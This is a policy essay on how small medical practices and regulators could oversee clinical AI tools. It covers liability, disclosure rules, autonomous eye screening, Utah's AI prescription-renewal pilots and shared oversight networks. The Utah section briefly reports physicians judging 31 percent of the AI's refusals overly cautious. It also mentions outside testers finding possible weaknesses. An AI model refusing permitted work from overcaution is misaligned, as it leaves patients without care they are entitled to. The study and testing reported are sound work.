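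For AI, the equivalent would be an outside program that plants errors among a doctor's drafts, so a small practice wouldn't need its own reviewer to write them. But five drafts would be too few. A doctor who catches a third of errors, about the average in the simulation, would catch at least four of five only about 5 percent of the time, but one who catches 80 percent would still fall short of that about a quarter of the time.

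When it works well, this design ensures that no patient depends on a check the deployer can't perform. It is also fairly strict with large organizations. A hospital with an AI committee would have to show that the committee can find a faulty model, and its doctors would face the same test as those in a small practice.

Colorado's draft rules contain a limited capability test. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a deployer violates the act if it can't explain how a tool influenced an unfavorable decision or accurately give the main reasons. The law firm Fisher Phillips concludes that employers in Colorado could not use a tool for employment decisions if its vendor can't supply reasons for its outputs. The test is limited because a deployer may be able to explain an output without being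 able to tell whether it is right. For example, an employer could accurately explain that a gap in someone's work history led to a low score without knowing whether such gaps predict job performance.

Capability-based rules fail mainly by excluding deployers that might have used a tool well. A medical practice can improve its doctors' skills, but it can't quickly acquire more patients. If the law required it to measure a model's sensitivity precisely for an uncommon condition, it might need twice as many patients as it has, and then it could not comply. Its patients would lose the tool even if it worked well for them.

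### HIPAA adjusts the safeguards but keeps the duty

The HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic health data, is a compromise between exempting small organizations and excluding them. Every organization it covers must analyze its risks and protect its data. When choosing how, the organization must consider its "size, complexity, and capabilities", its technical systems, the cost of the safeguards, and how likely and serious the risks are.

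The rule has long distinguished between "required" and "addressable" safeguards. If an organization decides that an addressable safeguard, such as automatic logoff, is not reasonable in its case, it must write down why and adopt an equivalent measure if one is reasonable. A practice with three doctors can therefore do less than a hospital, but it can't ignore the problem.

For AI, this approach would require every deployer to monitor its tools by a method it can manage. A large hospital might carry out a full local evaluation, while a practice might take its last 20 patients who were sent to hospital and look up how a model had scored them. Someone in the practice would at least be responsible for asking whether the score works.

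But this approach might protect patients less well from faulty AI than from data theft. A small practice can use encryption as strong as a large one's. Monitoring, however, becomes less informative as the number of patients falls, so a check that is reasonable for a small practice may still miss a serious fault.

Organizations can also treat flexible duties as paperwork, or neglect them. Most of the health organizations that the Office for Civil Rights audited in 2016 and 2017 had not done an adequate risk analysis, even though the rule requires all of them to do one. In January 2025 the government proposed ending the distinction between required and addressable safeguards, partly out of concern that some organizations treated "addressable" as "optional".

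### Fixed costs and equal risks

The best argument for lighter duties is that much of the cost of oversight is fixed. At $11,500, an audit like Stanford's would cost about $3,800 per doctor in a practice of three, but only $23 per doctor in a group of 500. Evaluating a tool is worth its cost when:

n × b > F

Here n is the number of patients, b is the evaluation's expected benefit per patient, and F is its fixed cost. If the benefit is $5 per patient, an $11,500 audit pays off with more than 2,300 patients, so it would be worthwhile for the practice, which has 6,000. If the benefit is only $1, the audit needs more than 11,500 patients to pay off. The benefit per patient is probably also lower in a small practice, since an audit with few cases is less likely to find a fault.

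A strict rule could therefore burden a small practice more than it helps, and the practice might give up the tool, which can also harm patients. The ophthalmologists in Sharma and colleagues' study gave fewer harmful answers when they started from AI drafts. If drafts were equally helpful in primary care, a rule that led small practices to abandon them would leave their patients worse off.

The opposing argument is that a wrong dose is just as dangerous in a three-person practice as in a hospital, and a patient in a rural county may have no other clinic. The formula is consistent with this, since it values the evaluation at $1 for every patient, but only patients at large clinics would get it.

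The cost argument also depends on each practice paying for its own evaluation. If a thousand practices with 6,000 patients each use the same model, a benefit of $1 per patient would total $6 million. A thousand separate audits would cost more than that, at $11.5 million, but a joint evaluation costing $1 million would be well worth it. High fixed costs are therefore a good reason not to require a full audit from every small practice, but they don't justify leaving the tool unchecked.

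The case for access is also stronger for some tools than for others. A drafting tool that reduces harmful answers can be worth using even if doctors review its drafts imperfectly. A risk score of unknown accuracy might save lives or direct attention to the wrong patients. Without monitoring, nobody can tell how much patients would lose if the practice stopped using it.

### Three designs applied to one practice

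The hypothetical practice presumably has fewer than 50 employees, so it would qualify for relief under a size-based rule like Colorado's. The table leaves aside Colorado's exemption for health care and shows what each kind of rule would probably mean for the practice's drafting tool and risk score. The last row adds a duty modeled on HIPAA.

| Design | Drafted replies | Risk score | Main danger |
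|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's size | Practice may use them | Practice may use it without monitoring | A faulty score goes unnoticed |
| Risk of the tool | Practice may use them for routine messages, and for medical advice only if the developer shows that doctors catch the errors | Practice needs a qualified outside evaluator | Regulator misjudges a tool, or no evaluator is available |
| Deployer's capability | Practice may use them if its doctors pass a test with planted errors | Depends on how precise the monitoring must be | Patients lose a useful tool |
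| Duty adjusted as in HIPAA | Practice may use them and audits a sample | Practice may use it and runs simple checks | Checks miss moderate faults or exist only on paper |

The risk-based design suits the drafting tool best. In the earlier example, doctors sent about 10 faulty drafts a week. Suppose half of the 300 weekly messages were routine and as prone to error as the rest, and the practice used drafts only for those. It would then send about 5 faulty drafts a week, most of them about matters such as appointments. The doctors would write 150 more replies themselves. If each one took 24 seconds longer than reviewing a draft, as in Sharma and colleagues' study, they would spend about an extra hour a week. They would also make some errors in those replies, so the restriction makes sense only if the drafts are worse than what the doctors would write.

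For the risk score, a size-based rule is the weakest design because it lets the practice use the score without requiring anyone to check whether it works. Under a capability-based rule, the result depends on the standard. The practice has enough hospitalizations to check the score's overall accuracy, though it would still need someone to do the analysis. It would fail if the law also required precise results for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients.

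A combination of designs would probably work better than any one alone. A regulator could let small practices use low-risk tools freely and impose a HIPAA-style duty on those using tools like the risk score, with a short list of checks that a practice can complete in a few hours. It could bar a tool when even those checks are impossible, for example because the EHR doesn't save past scores. The checks would catch a score that fails badly, but they would not show whether it works for smaller groups of patients.

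## Moving responsibility to developers, and AI that acts without a reviewer

A three-doctor practice can't find out whether its risk score works for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, but the company that supplies the score to a thousand such practices could. If each practice had 6,000 patients and the condition affected 2 percent of them, the practices would have 120,000 cases in total, including 12,000 in that group. That would be enough to measure the score's sensitivity in the group to within 1 percentage point.

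Legal scholars call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider", and many argue that the law should make that party pay for the harm. For faults in a model, this is usually the developer, which has the engineers and the test results and can correct the fault for every customer. Holding a few companies responsible could also cover much of the market, since 79 percent of hospitals with predictive tools get some from their EHR vendor, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. The practice is still better placed to prevent other harms, such as those that result when nobody calls a patient the score flagged.

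### Safeguards, monitoring and contracts

The most direct way to use the developer's advantage is to require safeguards in the product. An EHR could refuse to draft a reply to a message that mentions chest pain and send it to a nurse instead. It could also show the dose from the patient's chart beside any dose in a draft. Unlike a doctor's attention, these safeguards don't weaken on busy days. But they only cover dangers that someone foresaw, so a rule about chest pain won't help a patient who reports a sore calf caused by a blood clot.

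Developers can also monitor a product after they sell it. The EU's AI Act will require this for high-risk systems when those duties begin to apply, and American medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA. Decision support software that falls outside the definition of a device is subject to neither that reporting duty nor review before sale.

A developer that monitors only its overall results can miss local failures. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of cases at 990 practices and 40 percent at the other ten. Its overall sensitivity is 79.6 percent, which looks fine. Calculating sensitivity for each practice would reveal the ten failures, but the company needs to know what happened to the patients to do that. An EHR company may never learn that a patient with a low score went to a hospital in the next county. A company that supplies only the underlying model may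 see no outcomes.

Contracts could fill some of these gaps. A practice could ask for notice before a model changes, access to past scores, a switch to turn the feature off, and compensation if a fault in the software harms a patient. But a small practice generally accepts the vendor's standard terms. Even the extension centers, which worked with thousands of practices, had little influence over EHR vendors.

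Standard terms can also move responsibility away from developers. *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (Koppel and Kreda, 2009) described contracts that freed vendors from liability for errors in their software, including faults they already knew about. The justification was that a trained clinician should catch the software's mistakes before they affect the patient. Such a clause can't stop a patient from suing the vendor, but it can leave the practice to pay the resulting costs.

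### The federal disclosure rule and its repeal

For a short time, small practices got one of these protections without having to negotiate. ONC, the federal health IT agency, certifies EHR software, and its HTI-1 rule added conditions for software that includes predictive tools. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that from January 2025, developers had to give users 31 facts about each tool they offered. These included who had developed and funded the tool, its intended patients, training data, known risks and performance, and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also needed a process for managing the tool's risks.

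The rule had a wide reach because certified software supported the care provided by 78 percent of office-based physicians and more than 96 percent of hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. It required developers to disclose information but did not require good performance, and they could mark some items, such as results from outside test sites, as unavailable.

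This was more useful to some readers than to others. A label for the first Epic sepsis model would have had to include some information about how Epic defined sepsis and which inputs the model used. A data scientist who saw billing codes and antibiotic orders on it would have been suspicious, but a family doctor might not have noticed anything wrong. A label can still help doctors who don't understand it, because one researcher or medical society could read it and warn thousands of practices.

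In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the requirement as part of a broader rule, HTI-5. The proposal would have eliminated 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revised seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule of October 26, 2026 cut only 14 and revised seven (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026). But it still removed the AI disclosure requirement and the duty to manage risks, which both remain in force until December 28, 2026.

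According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons for removing the labels were that clinicians rarely opened them during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The government expects the whole of HTI-5, not just its AI provisions, to save $1.55 billion. A large majority of the public comments on the labels opposed removing them. Some pointed out that the labels were meant for the people who buy, govern and monitor a hospital's software.

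The commenters have the better argument about monitoring. Few doctors read a label between appointments, which is good evidence that the label does little for case review, but not much evidence about whether it helps someone choose a tool or work out why it fails. Pointing to the nondiscrimination rule is also odd, because a practice needs to know a tool's inputs to comply with it, and HTI-1 made the developer supply that information. After December 28 the practice will have to ask for it, and the developer may decline.

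Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital system can probably get them. Developers have already compiled the information and may keep publishing it voluntarily, which would also help small practices. But the certification program will not require them to describe new models.

Restoring the rule would not solve every problem. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that duties based on disclosure work poorly when many companies share responsibility for a system. When an EHR company builds on another firm's model, both could disclose everything they know and the practice still could not tell which of them should fix a fault.

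### Who checks the developer

A developer that evaluates its own product has an interest in good results. It can get them without dishonesty by reporting correct figures for a definition that suits its product better than it suits its customers, as Epic did with sepsis.

Payment can sharpen the conflict. Medicare is testing AI-assisted prior authorization, in which a company decides whether to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. The WISeR program operates in six states and pays its vendors partly from the savings on denied requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the program's records. Nonalgorithmic reports that, according to these records, AI approved 62 percent of requests in Texas, and the approval rate rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed requests. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. This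 shows that human reviewers in the program changed many outcomes, though the AI was not necessarily wrong in those cases, since the system might be designed to leave doubtful requests to people.

The same records show that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors in the first three months, over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. Medicare could do this because it was the customer, had the data, and could impose consequences. A three-doctor practice is only a very small customer of its EHR company, and it lacks both the data and the power to impose consequences. Moving duties to developers therefore works best if a third party can inspect the results.

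### The reviewer as a crumple zone

Green's objection that human oversight shifts blame to the overseer also applies to developers, who can be harder to hold responsible when there is a nominal reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the person nearest to an automated system with a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the company behind it, because the blame falls on a human who had limited control over what happened.

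One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame went to the operators. A valve was stuck open, but a light on their control panel seemed to show that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made mistakes, but they were working from a display that someone else had designed badly.

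The doctor with the risk score is in a similar position, because she has little control over the model. If she relies on a low score and the patient comes to harm, a lawyer can point out that the final decision was hers. She is in a stronger position with a drafted reply, because the evidence she needs to check it is in the chart. But a rule that blames the doctor each time won't prevent most of these errors if doctors overlook as many as they did in the portal simulation.

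American courts have decided few malpractice cases that depend on a clinician's use of AI, so much of the evidence about blame comes from experiments. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

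| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| AI found the problem, and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |
| Same, but half of the AI's positive findings are false | 49% | 73% |

Radiologists who agreed with a mistaken AI fared about as well with jurors as those who used no AI, but those who overrode a correct AI fared much worse. A doctor who worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to go along with a warning she believes is false, even though oversight laws are meant to get her to reject it. In an older experiment on treatment advice (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), jurors were also easier on physicians who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care than on those who rejected it.

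The last row of the table suggests that telling jurors the AI's error rate could be a partial remedy. Mock jurors in the brain bleed case were much more forgiving once they knew how often the AI raised false alarms, though the smaller effect in the cancer case could be due to chance. They were also individuals reading short case descriptions about radiologists, while real jurors hear experts and deliberate together. To use this defense, a doctor needs to know the AI's error rate, which a small practice can seldom measure itself. The disclosures that HTI-5 removes would sometimes have supplied that rate.

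Medical boards have mostly put responsibility on the physician. In guidance from April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards said that a physician who chooses to use AI is responsible for how she responds to its recommendations and accountable for any resulting harm. This standard makes more sense for a tool she chose and can check than for one that arrived in an automatic update.

### Eye screening without a reader

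If a reviewer can't do much to prevent errors, one alternative is to remove the reviewer and make the developer answer for the output. A working example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. People with diabetes need regular eye exams, and many don't get them because the exams require an appointment with another doctor.

In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at the practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether there is more than mild retinopathy. If there is, the practice refers the patient to an eye specialist; otherwise the patient comes back in a year.

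In *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested an autonomous AI for diabetic eye disease on 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy, at ten primary care sites. The people who photographed patients' eyes for the AI had no eye-imaging experience and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and an independent reading center graded those images without seeing the AI's results. The AI identified 87 percent of patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 91 percent of the others. It gave a usable result for 96 percent of patients whose eyes could be photographed well enough to grade.

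If 100 of every 1,000 patients had the disease, these rates would mean 87 correct referrals, 13 missed cases and about 84 unnecessary referrals. Those errors are tolerable because an unnecessary referral leads to a normal eye exam, and a missed patient usually gets another chance a year later, while retinopathy tends to progress slowly. The trial is old by AI standards, but it tested whether ordinary staff in ordinary clinics can get accurate results, which is what a small practice needs to know.

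The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. In 2019, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous AI should do the same. The medical practice remains responsible for the steps its staff can control, such as taking the photographs properly and making the referral.

Adoption was slow at first. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Wu, Wu and colleagues found about 15,000 claims for autonomous retinal screening up to June 2023, though some 38 million people in the US have diabetes. Their database doesn't cover every exam, and competing products have since entered the market, but a lack of reviewers was not the only obstacle to adoption.

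More patients get screened where clinics use autonomous AI. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Increases Screening and Follow-up for Diabetic Retinopathy in Youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of 164 patients aged 8 to 21. Everyone offered the AI exam at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22 percent of those referred to an eye doctor completed an eye exam. However, only 64 percent of the patients flagged by the AI then saw a specialist.

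### Utah's prescription pilot

Prescription renewals are a much harder test. In January 2026 Utah let Doctronic, a company with a health chatbot and a telehealth service, use AI to renew prescriptions under a program that temporarily waives state rules. Doctronic is both the developer and the deployer. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to have the expertise, money and monitoring plans to run the system responsibly, which no one could expect of a small practice.

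The AI can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It can't start a drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Patients first prove their identity and upload a photo of the pill bottle or label. The system compares the prescription with a national database, and then the patient answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any lab tests the drug requires. Unclear or complicated cases go to a physician, and patients can ask for one at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can send it back to a physician.

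The agreement reduces human review in stages:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent |

The pilot therefore moves from reviewing cases toward monitoring the system. Doctronic is responsible for the monitoring and reports monthly to the state, which can end the pilot at any time. Patients keep their right to sue. The company also has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI, according to Medical Economics (2026).

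On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the program, which it had learned about only after the launch. It argued that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check whether the drug still works, and that patients who miss these checks may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This answered the immediate concern, but the pilot is meant to test whether the state can stop requiring that review. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

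The first results look good on the surface. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and that the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91 percent of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In total, 97 percent of the recommendations had the approval of at least one physician. Physicians considered 31 percent of the AI's refusals overly cautious.

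The 97 percent figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second physician saw only cases in which the first had withheld approval. A second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Both physicians worked for Doctronic and relied on information that the AI had gathered, so they could have missed anything it failed to ask about. Agreement with a physician is also an imperfect measure, since physicians overlook many errors in other AI outputs. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, which is a fairer comparison. The state has started an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list.

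According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, no one had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, but the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the office considered harm to typical users unlikely. A small pilot can't rule out rare harms. Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase suffered serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.2 percent, and after 1,250 patients without serious harm it could still be about 0.25 percent.

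The pilot was still in phase 1 after seven months, and it is unclear exactly how phase 2 will work. Fierce Healthcare describes a 10 percent sample, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients. This matters because samples often miss rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 2,000 renewals a month and two of them are dangerous. A 10 percent sample has about a one in five chance of including at least one of them, and the reviewer would still have to recognize the problem.

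Utah has meanwhile gone further with a pilot, begun in the fall of 2026, in which AI from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams to adults. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a physician reviews the prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them, and later checks only a weekly sample. The task is narrower than renewing prescriptions in most respects, though a first prescription sounds riskier. The system excludes severe acne and oral drugs, and it can choose only from treatments that people approved in advance.

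### Which tasks can do without a reviewer

Eye screening is a good candidate for autonomy because it has a narrow scope, an outcome that others can measure, and a safe fallback when the AI is wrong or unsure. The table compares it with prescription renewals and with the hypothetical practice's two tools if they were used without review.

| Task | Scope | How someone could detect errors | If the AI is wrong or unsure |
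|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | One disease, one type of image | Specialists grade the same eyes | Referral, or another exam in a year |
| Prescription renewal | 192 drugs for many conditions | Physicians review cases; harm may appear later and elsewhere | A physician or pharmacist can step in, if someone notices |
| Replies to patients | Anything a patient might ask | Someone compares replies with charts | Patient may act on bad advice |
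| Choosing whom to call, by risk score | One outcome, every kind of patient | Compare scores with later hospitalizations | Patient with a low score gets no call |

Drafted replies as a whole are a poor candidate by this standard, though a system that only confirmed appointment times could be a good one. The risk score has a measurable outcome but a weak fallback, because a frail patient it overlooks won't know that anything has gone wrong.

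Renewals are in between, and the main concern is the breadth of the drug list. It includes allergy pills, which few people would worry about, but also blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. For some drugs, the AI also lacks information that a clinic could easily get. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that the AI can't take the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while a pharmacist can. A safer design might start with drugs that need no measurements and add others as evidence accumulates.

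The pilot is fairly compared with the care patients would otherwise get, which is not always a careful reassessment. Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A patient who runs out of blood pressure medicine while waiting for an appointment is at risk too. Access is therefore a serious argument for the pilot, but there is little evidence so far on whether it helps patients take their medicines more reliably or stay healthier.

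Another objection is that narrow limits tend to widen. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once it has shown the system is safe, and one of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests after physicians found it too cautious. Both changes could be sensible, but either would make the earlier results less informative, since fewer refusals usually mean more wrong approvals.

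The legal basis is also uncertain. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that a state can't waive federal rules and asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The FDA reviewed the eye screening system before any practice relied on it.

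Finally, a developer's acceptance of liability helps a patient harmed by a wrong renewal only if the developer can pay and the patient can prove what happened. The patient would need records of what the AI asked and why it approved the drug. Doctronic promises to log every decision, but the agreement exempts its AI from the usual telehealth duty to make medical records available to patients. The state says it has since improved the requirements for health records and continuity of care. Without such records, a patient's regular doctor might not learn that the AI had renewed a drug the doctor meant to stop.

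## Sharing oversight capacity between organizations

Developers can test their products on far more patients than a small practice has, but they have a stake in the results. Small deployers could get a more independent check by sharing analysts and combining their patients' data.

Medicine already shares scarce expertise in areas other than AI. Telestroke programs, for example, connect rural regions with specialists at stroke centers. According to *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations*, such programs help when experts know what to do but small sites lack those experts. When nobody knows the best approach yet, specialty societies collect results from many organizations in national registries. AI oversight needs both kinds of sharing, because analysts know how to measure a model's sensitivity, but nobody has established how often a small practice should audit its AI-drafted replies.

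The table shows how each arrangement would probably work for the three-doctor practice.

| Arrangement | Who does the work | What data moves | Who can stop the system | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a health system | The system's analysts | Full records, within one organization | The system | The system |
| Contracting with a health system or network | The partner's analysts | Scores and records, under a contract | The practice, unless the partner runs its EHR | The practice, through fees or dues |
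| Assistance network or extension service | Advisers and the practice's staff | Little, unless the advisers run a joint evaluation | The practice | Grants or taxpayers |
| Certification | The practice, while a certifier checks its procedures | Policies and monitoring records | The practice | The applicant |
| Pooled registry | Central analysts, with follow-up at the practice | AI outputs and outcomes, without names | The practice | Participants, grants or developers |
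| Software that checks software | A second AI system and whoever reads its warnings | Outputs and the records behind them | The practice or the EHR company | The practice or the EHR company |

Even where the practice has the right to stop a system, it needs an EHR that can switch off the feature.

### Joining or hiring a larger organization

A practice that sells itself to a health system gets the most complete support, because the system's analysts can use the practice's records directly and can fix or remove a faulty tool. Hospitals that belong to health systems test their AI more often than independent hospitals do, though central staff may overlook the smallest sites. The practice also loses its independence, which is a lot to give up for help with software.

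A contract lets the practice stay independent. *Rural Health Transformation Program* (2025), a notice from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services inviting states to apply for federal money, describes rural health networks whose members make some decisions jointly but remain autonomous. Members can share data analysts, IT services and AI tools. The seven existing networks it gives as examples show that small rural organizations can share staff, but not that they already monitor AI together.

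Community health centers, which provide primary care to underserved populations, have similar organizations. The Iowa Primary Care Association gives 14 of them training, technical help and shared services, according to CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026). At $100 an hour, a full-time analyst would cost a group of this size about $200,000 a year, or $14,300 per member. Each member would pay a little more than the $11,500 cost of one audit like Stanford's, and the analyst would have time for about 17 such audits a year. The members would benefit most if they used the same few tools.

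OCHIN, a nonprofit health technology network, works on a larger scale, with more than 50 employees on a federally funded program for health centers that use six different EHR systems (OCHIN, 2025). Garcia recommends testing AI tools locally through a shared network of this kind in *AI in Safety Net Facilities*, a presentation to state legislators. The network and its staff already exist, but the testing is a proposal.

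### Advisers for many small sites

The Health AI Partnership, which Duke University's health innovation institute helps lead, sends advisers to organizations that lack their own AI staff. It includes at least 22 health care organizations and other partners (Hasan, 2025, *Bridging the AI Digital Divide*). A site applies with a use of AI that it considers a priority. If the partnership accepts it, advisers meet with the site several times a month to evaluate products, negotiate with vendors and design pilots, according to an interview in *Executive Insights*. Most of this work comes before or soon after a purchase, but monitoring has to continue for as long as the site uses the tool.

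The program is still tiny. Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* reports that the partnership chose five sites for its new practice network. Healthcare Innovation's *NACHC, eClinicalWorks Partner to Advance AI at Community Health Centers* puts the number of community health centers in the country at 1,512, so even if all five sites were community health centers, they would be about one in 300. So far the partnership has shown that advisers can work with small sites, but not that those sites catch more faulty tools as a result.

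NACHC's *AI Action Plan RFI* (2025), a submission to the federal government from the health centers' national association, reports strong demand for guidance and technical support. Written guidance is easier to supply than staff. AHA (2026) recommends that rural hospitals check how well a model fits their patients and form a governance team with clinical, legal, cybersecurity and informatics expertise, but a hospital whose only biller also does the IT work can't form that team.

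*Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* proposes a national version of this help, partly inspired by the regional centers that helped practices adopt EHRs. Hubs would connect small organizations with lawyers, vendors and better-equipped health systems. Nobody has built such a service for AI on a national scale, though some pieces exist. CalTRC, California's telehealth resource center, already advises small clinics to pause if a vendor can't clearly explain how it validates a tool and monitors it for bias. Clinics can follow this advice by calling the vendor, without doing any statistical analysis themselves.

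An extension service could do the statistics too. Suppose a regional center serves 300 practices that use six EHR products, each with ten AI models. At 75 hours per model, auditing all 60 every year would take 4,500 hours. Collecting data and explaining the results would take another ten hours per practice, bringing the total to 7,500 hours, the work of about four people. At $100 an hour, this would cost $750,000, or $2,500 per practice. A practice that audited its ten models alone would spend $75,000 and learn less, because it has fewer patients.

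### The $50 billion rural health program

Federal money for rural health care could pay for such centers. The Rural Health Transformation Program gives states $10 billion a year for five years. First-year awards ranged from $147 million for New Jersey to $281 million for Texas, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Rural Health Transformation Program*. Fifty regional centers at $750,000 each would cost $37.5 million a year, less than half a percent of the program's annual budget.

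States may spend the money on training and technical assistance for AI in rural hospitals, help with choosing vendors, and shared data analysis. KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* reviewed the states' plans and found that states want AI to automate tasks such as charting, coding and referrals. Mississippi also wants predictive models to guide emergency medics' triage and treatment decisions, and several states want AI to search charts for patients at risk, much as the three-doctor practice's score does.

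CMS asked states to explain how they would judge whether new technology suits rural clinicians and patients. It also required at least four measurable outcomes for each initiative, but told states a formal evaluation was "not required". A CMS spokesperson told KFF Health News that the agency has no reporting requirements specific to AI, though it is working on a form for overall progress and outcomes.

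Many states' applications mention tracking only how widely organizations adopt AI. Vermont, for example, will pay for tools that draft visit notes and require recipients to report how many clinicians and patients the tools serve, but not how much time they save. Connecticut plans a better measure: how often AI-powered monitoring devices trigger accurate alerts. This resembles positive predictive value, but it doesn't count the emergencies the devices miss.

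Critics worry that rural organizations will buy tools before they can judge them. Jordan Everson, who led one of the analyses of hospital AI use and formerly worked in the federal health IT office, thinks the risk of regrettable contracts is "pretty high". Buyers also have little research to guide them. KFF Health News cites a paper that found only 26 peer-reviewed studies of AI in rural health care between 2010 and April 2025, few of which analyzed implementation or outcomes.

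The criticism is fair for the program as a whole, but not for several states that are using their awards to set up groups that will help rural organizations vet, choose or monitor AI. CMS allows such groups but doesn't require them, so whether a clinic gets this help depends on where it is.

The program's payment rules also favor fast deployment. A state must spend each year's award by the end of the following fiscal year or lose what is left, and its later awards depend partly on meeting its milestones. A state can easily show that it has installed 500 note-drafting tools, but it gets no obvious credit for finding that 200 were not worth keeping. From 2028, CMS will also consider measurable benefits, such as better health or lower costs, when it scores many initiatives. By then clinics will have signed many of the contracts, and CMS won't be able to tell from a statewide fall in hospitalizations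 which AI tool contributed. The program could therefore narrow the rural gap in AI use that Whitacre measured but not the gap in evaluation.

States could learn from each other's mistakes, but they don't have to publish their progress reports (Zionts, 2026, *$50B Rural Health Transformation Program Needs More Transparency, Groups Say*). CMS does plan audits, site visits and webinars on lessons learned, according to GAO. In November 2026, after second-year awards came nine days late, 18 Democrats in Congress complained of "an alarming lack of public transparency" (Tribble, 2026, *Democrats Demand Answers From Oz After Delay in $50B Rural Health Awards*), though they were concerned mainly with funding and hospital closures. Without published reports, states may consider an AI tool without knowing that it has failed elsewhere.

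### Certification and shared incident reports

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* in September 2025. *RUAIH* acknowledges that many organizations can't monitor AI alone. An organization's own staff, an outside company or the vendor can do the monitoring, and the contract should specify which. The guidance recommends that organizations check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than tools for paperwork, and use their existing safety and quality teams where possible. It also recommends that, before buying a tool, they ask whether the vendor will test it on a sample that represents their own patients.

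The guidance also recommends confidential reporting of AI-related safety events to an independent body, which could find patterns that don't show up at any single site. Suppose a fault harms a patient in one of every 10,000 visits. A practice with 10,000 visits a year would have about one case and probably treat it as a one-off. A thousand such practices would have about 1,000 cases, so the body would get about ten reports even if staff recognized and reported only one case in a hundred. Reporting takes little effort, but it is voluntary, and busy staff may see no benefit in filling out a form.

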